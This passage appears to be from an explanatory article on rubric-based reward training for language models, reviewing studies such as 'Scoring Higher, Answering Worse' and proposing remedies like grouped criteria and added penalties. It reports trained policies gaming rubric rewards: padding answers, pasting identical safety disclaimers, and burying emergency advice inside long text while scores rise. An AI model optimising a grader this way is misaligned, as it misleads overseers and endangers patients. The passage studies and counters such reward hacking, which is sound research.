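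The judges' instructions may have enlarged these declines. The judges had to count false claims, and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The correctness score depended on the number of errors, so an answer with one or two minor errors earned a 5 and one with five or more earned a 1. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training, so they could lose marks for correctness even if the share of false claims stayed the same.

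There is some sign that they can. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria that reward including something tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). More false medical claims are still bad for a patient, but they don't mean that the policy became less accurate per claim.

### What the rubrics leave out

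Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics contain too few penalties. A rubric's author can list the facts, warnings and headings an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or ramble. The researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

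| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and topics included | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety disclaimers included | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Unwanted content avoided | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, yet the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers as slightly less safe. A policy can earn credit for a disclaimer by adding the same sentence to every answer.

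These figures fit the explanation but don't test it, because every policy trained on the same kind of rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. They repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is on errors and unwanted content, and found a smaller conflict. Excluding ties, the rubric favored the trained policy while judges without the rubric favored the starting model on 33% of prompts, compared with 70% of the original prompts. But the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so their extra penalties can't explain why its answers were better there. Its answers also grew less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times.

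Rubrics can also lack criteria that separate a good answer from an excellent one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone and tested whether the rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's own preferences. They matched on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. (Ties counted as mismatches, so 40.3% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.)

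The researchers then showed GPT-4.1 pairs of very good answers and had it revise each rubric to capture the differences. With four such pairs per prompt, the match on the stronger model's answers rose to 49.2%. In long training runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while rubrics revised with several varied pairs delayed the decline. New penalties made up only 6.6% of the revisions to the health rubrics, so missing penalties are probably not the only gap. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the results, so an independent judge might find a smaller benefit.

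### A steeper fall on physicians' criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that responses can meet more criteria and still be worse because of the way rubrics add up credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, using the usual weighted sum of criteria as the reward, and then measured rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the model's score on the criteria that HealthBench provides for each conversation. Appropriateness is its score on 34 criteria that physicians agreed on for recurring situations, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Neither set of criteria was used in training.

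DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both coverage and appropriateness. Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

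The researchers repeated the training and tested a checkpoint every 50 steps on 300 prompts. More than 60% of the loss in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when the score fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It reached 23.8 by step 300, the end of training. In the rubric studies described earlier, the stronger judges' scores on medical prompts kept rising for 200 steps or more. Stopping training when such a score peaks may therefore be too late to prevent this kind of loss.

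The size of the loss depends heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Appropriateness before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | −19.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | −8.2 |

As noted earlier, Doubao-lite, the judge from the training grader's model family, increasingly passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. Much of the 28-point fall may therefore come from answers that look acceptable to a lenient judge, and a stricter grader could reduce this problem. But even by Doubao-lite's scores, appropriateness fell while coverage rose by 17.7 points, so lenient grading doesn't explain the whole conflict.

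Models applied the physicians' criteria in all these tests, and no clinician graded the trained policies' answers. Overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another, and on emergency referrals it agreed just as well. It did worst on the criteria for complex responses, scoring 0.45 against the average physician's 0.57. This is a concern because the trained policy's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's.

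### How easy criteria outweigh a missed decision

In a weighted sum, credit for one criterion can make up for failure on another. Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain, and the rubric has six criteria with a total weight of 30. One criterion, with a weight of 10, is telling the user to call an ambulance now. The other five have a weight of 4 each: naming a heart attack as a possible cause, saying what to do while waiting, listing risk factors, describing likely tests and explaining medical terms.

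Answer A is short, but it tells the user to call, names the likely cause and says what to do while waiting. It scores 18/30. Answer B never tells the user to call but meets the other five criteria, and it scores 20/30. The dangerous answer gets the higher score even though the grader has made no mistake.

One remedy is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Here the first three criteria form an emergency group with a weight of 18, and the last three form a background group with a weight of 12. Answer C meets all six criteria but puts the advice to call after 2,000 characters of background.

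| Answer | Weighted sum | Ambulance criterion weighted three times | Grouped | Grouped, with no emergency credit for buried advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, no background | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B: no advice to call | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C: advice buried | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

B can win because scoring is additive, but either a larger weight or grouping puts A ahead of it. Neither change puts A ahead of C, which can win because no criterion covers where the advice should appear, so there is no penalty for misplacing it.

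Grouping also changes what the policy gains by improving. If the policy meets each criterion independently, a small increase in its chance of meeting one criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to:

weighted sum: criterion's weight / total weight

grouped: (group's weight / total weight) × chance of meeting all the group's other criteria

Suppose the policy's responses include the advice to call 20% of the time and meet each of the other two emergency criteria 90% of the time. Under the weighted sum, including that advice more often raises the reward 2.5 times as much as an equal increase in how often responses name the cause. Under grouping, it raises the reward 4.5 times as much, because the advice to call is usually the unmet criterion in the group.

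A criterion's weight in the rubric may also differ from its actual influence in training. Fan and colleagues show that when a grader gives each criterion a continuous score instead of a yes or no, the criterion's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the average difference in score between responses that meet it and those that don't. With Mistral-7B as the grader, this difference averaged 22 points with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal weights could have quite unequal influence.

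*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the weighted sum before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding correct material that no criterion required raised it by 22.7. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about the same as the 1.1-point change from rewording alone.

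When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the score (−0.3 points), but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8. A likely reason for the small drop is that many groups were already incomplete, so losing another criterion in them did not lower the score further. At least at the start of training, grouping therefore seems to work mainly by removing the reward for easy additions, not by heavily penalizing a missed decision.

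### Testing the two explanations

The researchers also trained policies with the weighted-sum setup, changing one thing at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored all of them, and each figure for a trained policy is the average of three runs.

| Training setup | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
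| Shorter limit on answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Critical criteria weighted three times | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| One criterion for appropriateness added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Cutting answer length by 42% recovered almost none of the loss. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit from much shorter ones. The stronger KL penalty recovered most of the loss and kept answers short, but it eliminated two thirds of the gain in coverage. The researchers conclude that it helped only by stopping the policy from learning.

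Giving critical criteria larger weights didn't help either. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, this change would have raised the critical criteria's share of the total weight from 13.5% to about 38%. In the chest-pain example, a larger weight was enough to put A ahead of B. The fact that it didn't help here suggests that many of the trained policy's answers were more like C, with the right advice somewhere in a long text.

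Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. The worst of the three grouped runs scored 31.9, above the best weighted-sum run at 28.4. With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, grouping was also about 8 points ahead, so the improvement doesn't depend on one judge.

This supports the case against adding up separate verdicts, but the way the verdicts were combined may not be the only cause. The training grader read each group of criteria together and gave one verdict on it, so grouping may also have changed how it read the answers. Grading each criterion separately and then applying the all-or-nothing rule to the verdicts would separate the two effects. A strict rule doesn't seem essential, since a single overall score for the whole checklist did at least as well.

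The same experiments support the missing-penalty explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. It made up between a sixth and a third of the new total weight. Even with a weighted sum, adding this criterion recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping. By GPT-5.6-luna's scores, it recovered only 3.6 points, less than half as much as grouping.

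The added criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria measure, so some improvement was likely. The criterion was also sensitive mainly to extra material. The training grader marked it unmet on 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, on 81.7% after the researchers added terms from the rubric, and on 57.1% after they deleted the key sentence.

The two remedies worked better together. ProRubric, the researchers' proposed method, groups the criteria, rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition under which the group fails. The appropriateness score was 36.8 with ProRubric alone and 43.1 with ProRubric and the added criterion, which recovered about 60% of the loss. The evidence supports both explanations, but even with both remedies, appropriateness was still 11 points below the untrained model's.

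Other researchers have proposed different rules for combining verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Under this rule, B in the chest-pain example would score zero if the advice to call were essential, but C would keep full marks. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts each criterion's score for its dependence on others, so a response can't get full credit for a later step if it missed the one that step relies on. Adding penalties is the more direct remedy for C, but Yang and colleagues note that someone has to write them.

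### Cases where training on a rubric helped

The conflict is clearest in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained policies on science, dialogue and writing. Two judges compared the answers without a rubric, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro separately scored them on four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and avoiding repetition. The preference figures below leave out ties and pairs where a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

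| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model | Change on the four general criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

In writing, training on the rubric helped by every measure. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy, though GPT-5.6-luna only narrowly. In science, the judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers.

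In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, even though those answers almost never passed its own check for repetition and unneeded material. The untrained model's answers passed that check 35% to 42% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall preferences apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the extra length. Whether the trained policy's science answers are worse therefore depends on how much a reader values completeness over focus, and more accurate grading of each criterion can't settle that.

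The best evidence from human judges is more favourable. In the co-scientist study by Goel and colleagues, experts thought the trained policy's research plan met the stated requirements better in 77.1% of comparisons, but was clearer to carry out in only 43.7%. This resembles the pattern in medicine, where more complete answers were harder to use, but here the experts still preferred the trained policy's plans overall.

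The reward in that study included safeguards that an ordinary checklist lacks. Besides the general guidelines mentioned earlier, it had a length limit. A plan of more than 750 words lost a full point, as much as the entire rubric was worth. When the researchers removed the guidelines in a test with a smaller policy, its score from Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 29.7% to 19.8%. But Claude graded with the same guidelines, so some drop was to be expected. The experts didn't compare policies trained with and without the safeguards, so it's unclear whether the safeguards explain their preference.

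*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports gains that persisted when two judges rated the answers without the rubric. Those judges saw a reference answer and rated correctness, completeness and relevance on a single scale from 1 to 10. Their instructions didn't mention conciseness, the quality that fell most in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, so the ratings could have missed a similar drop.
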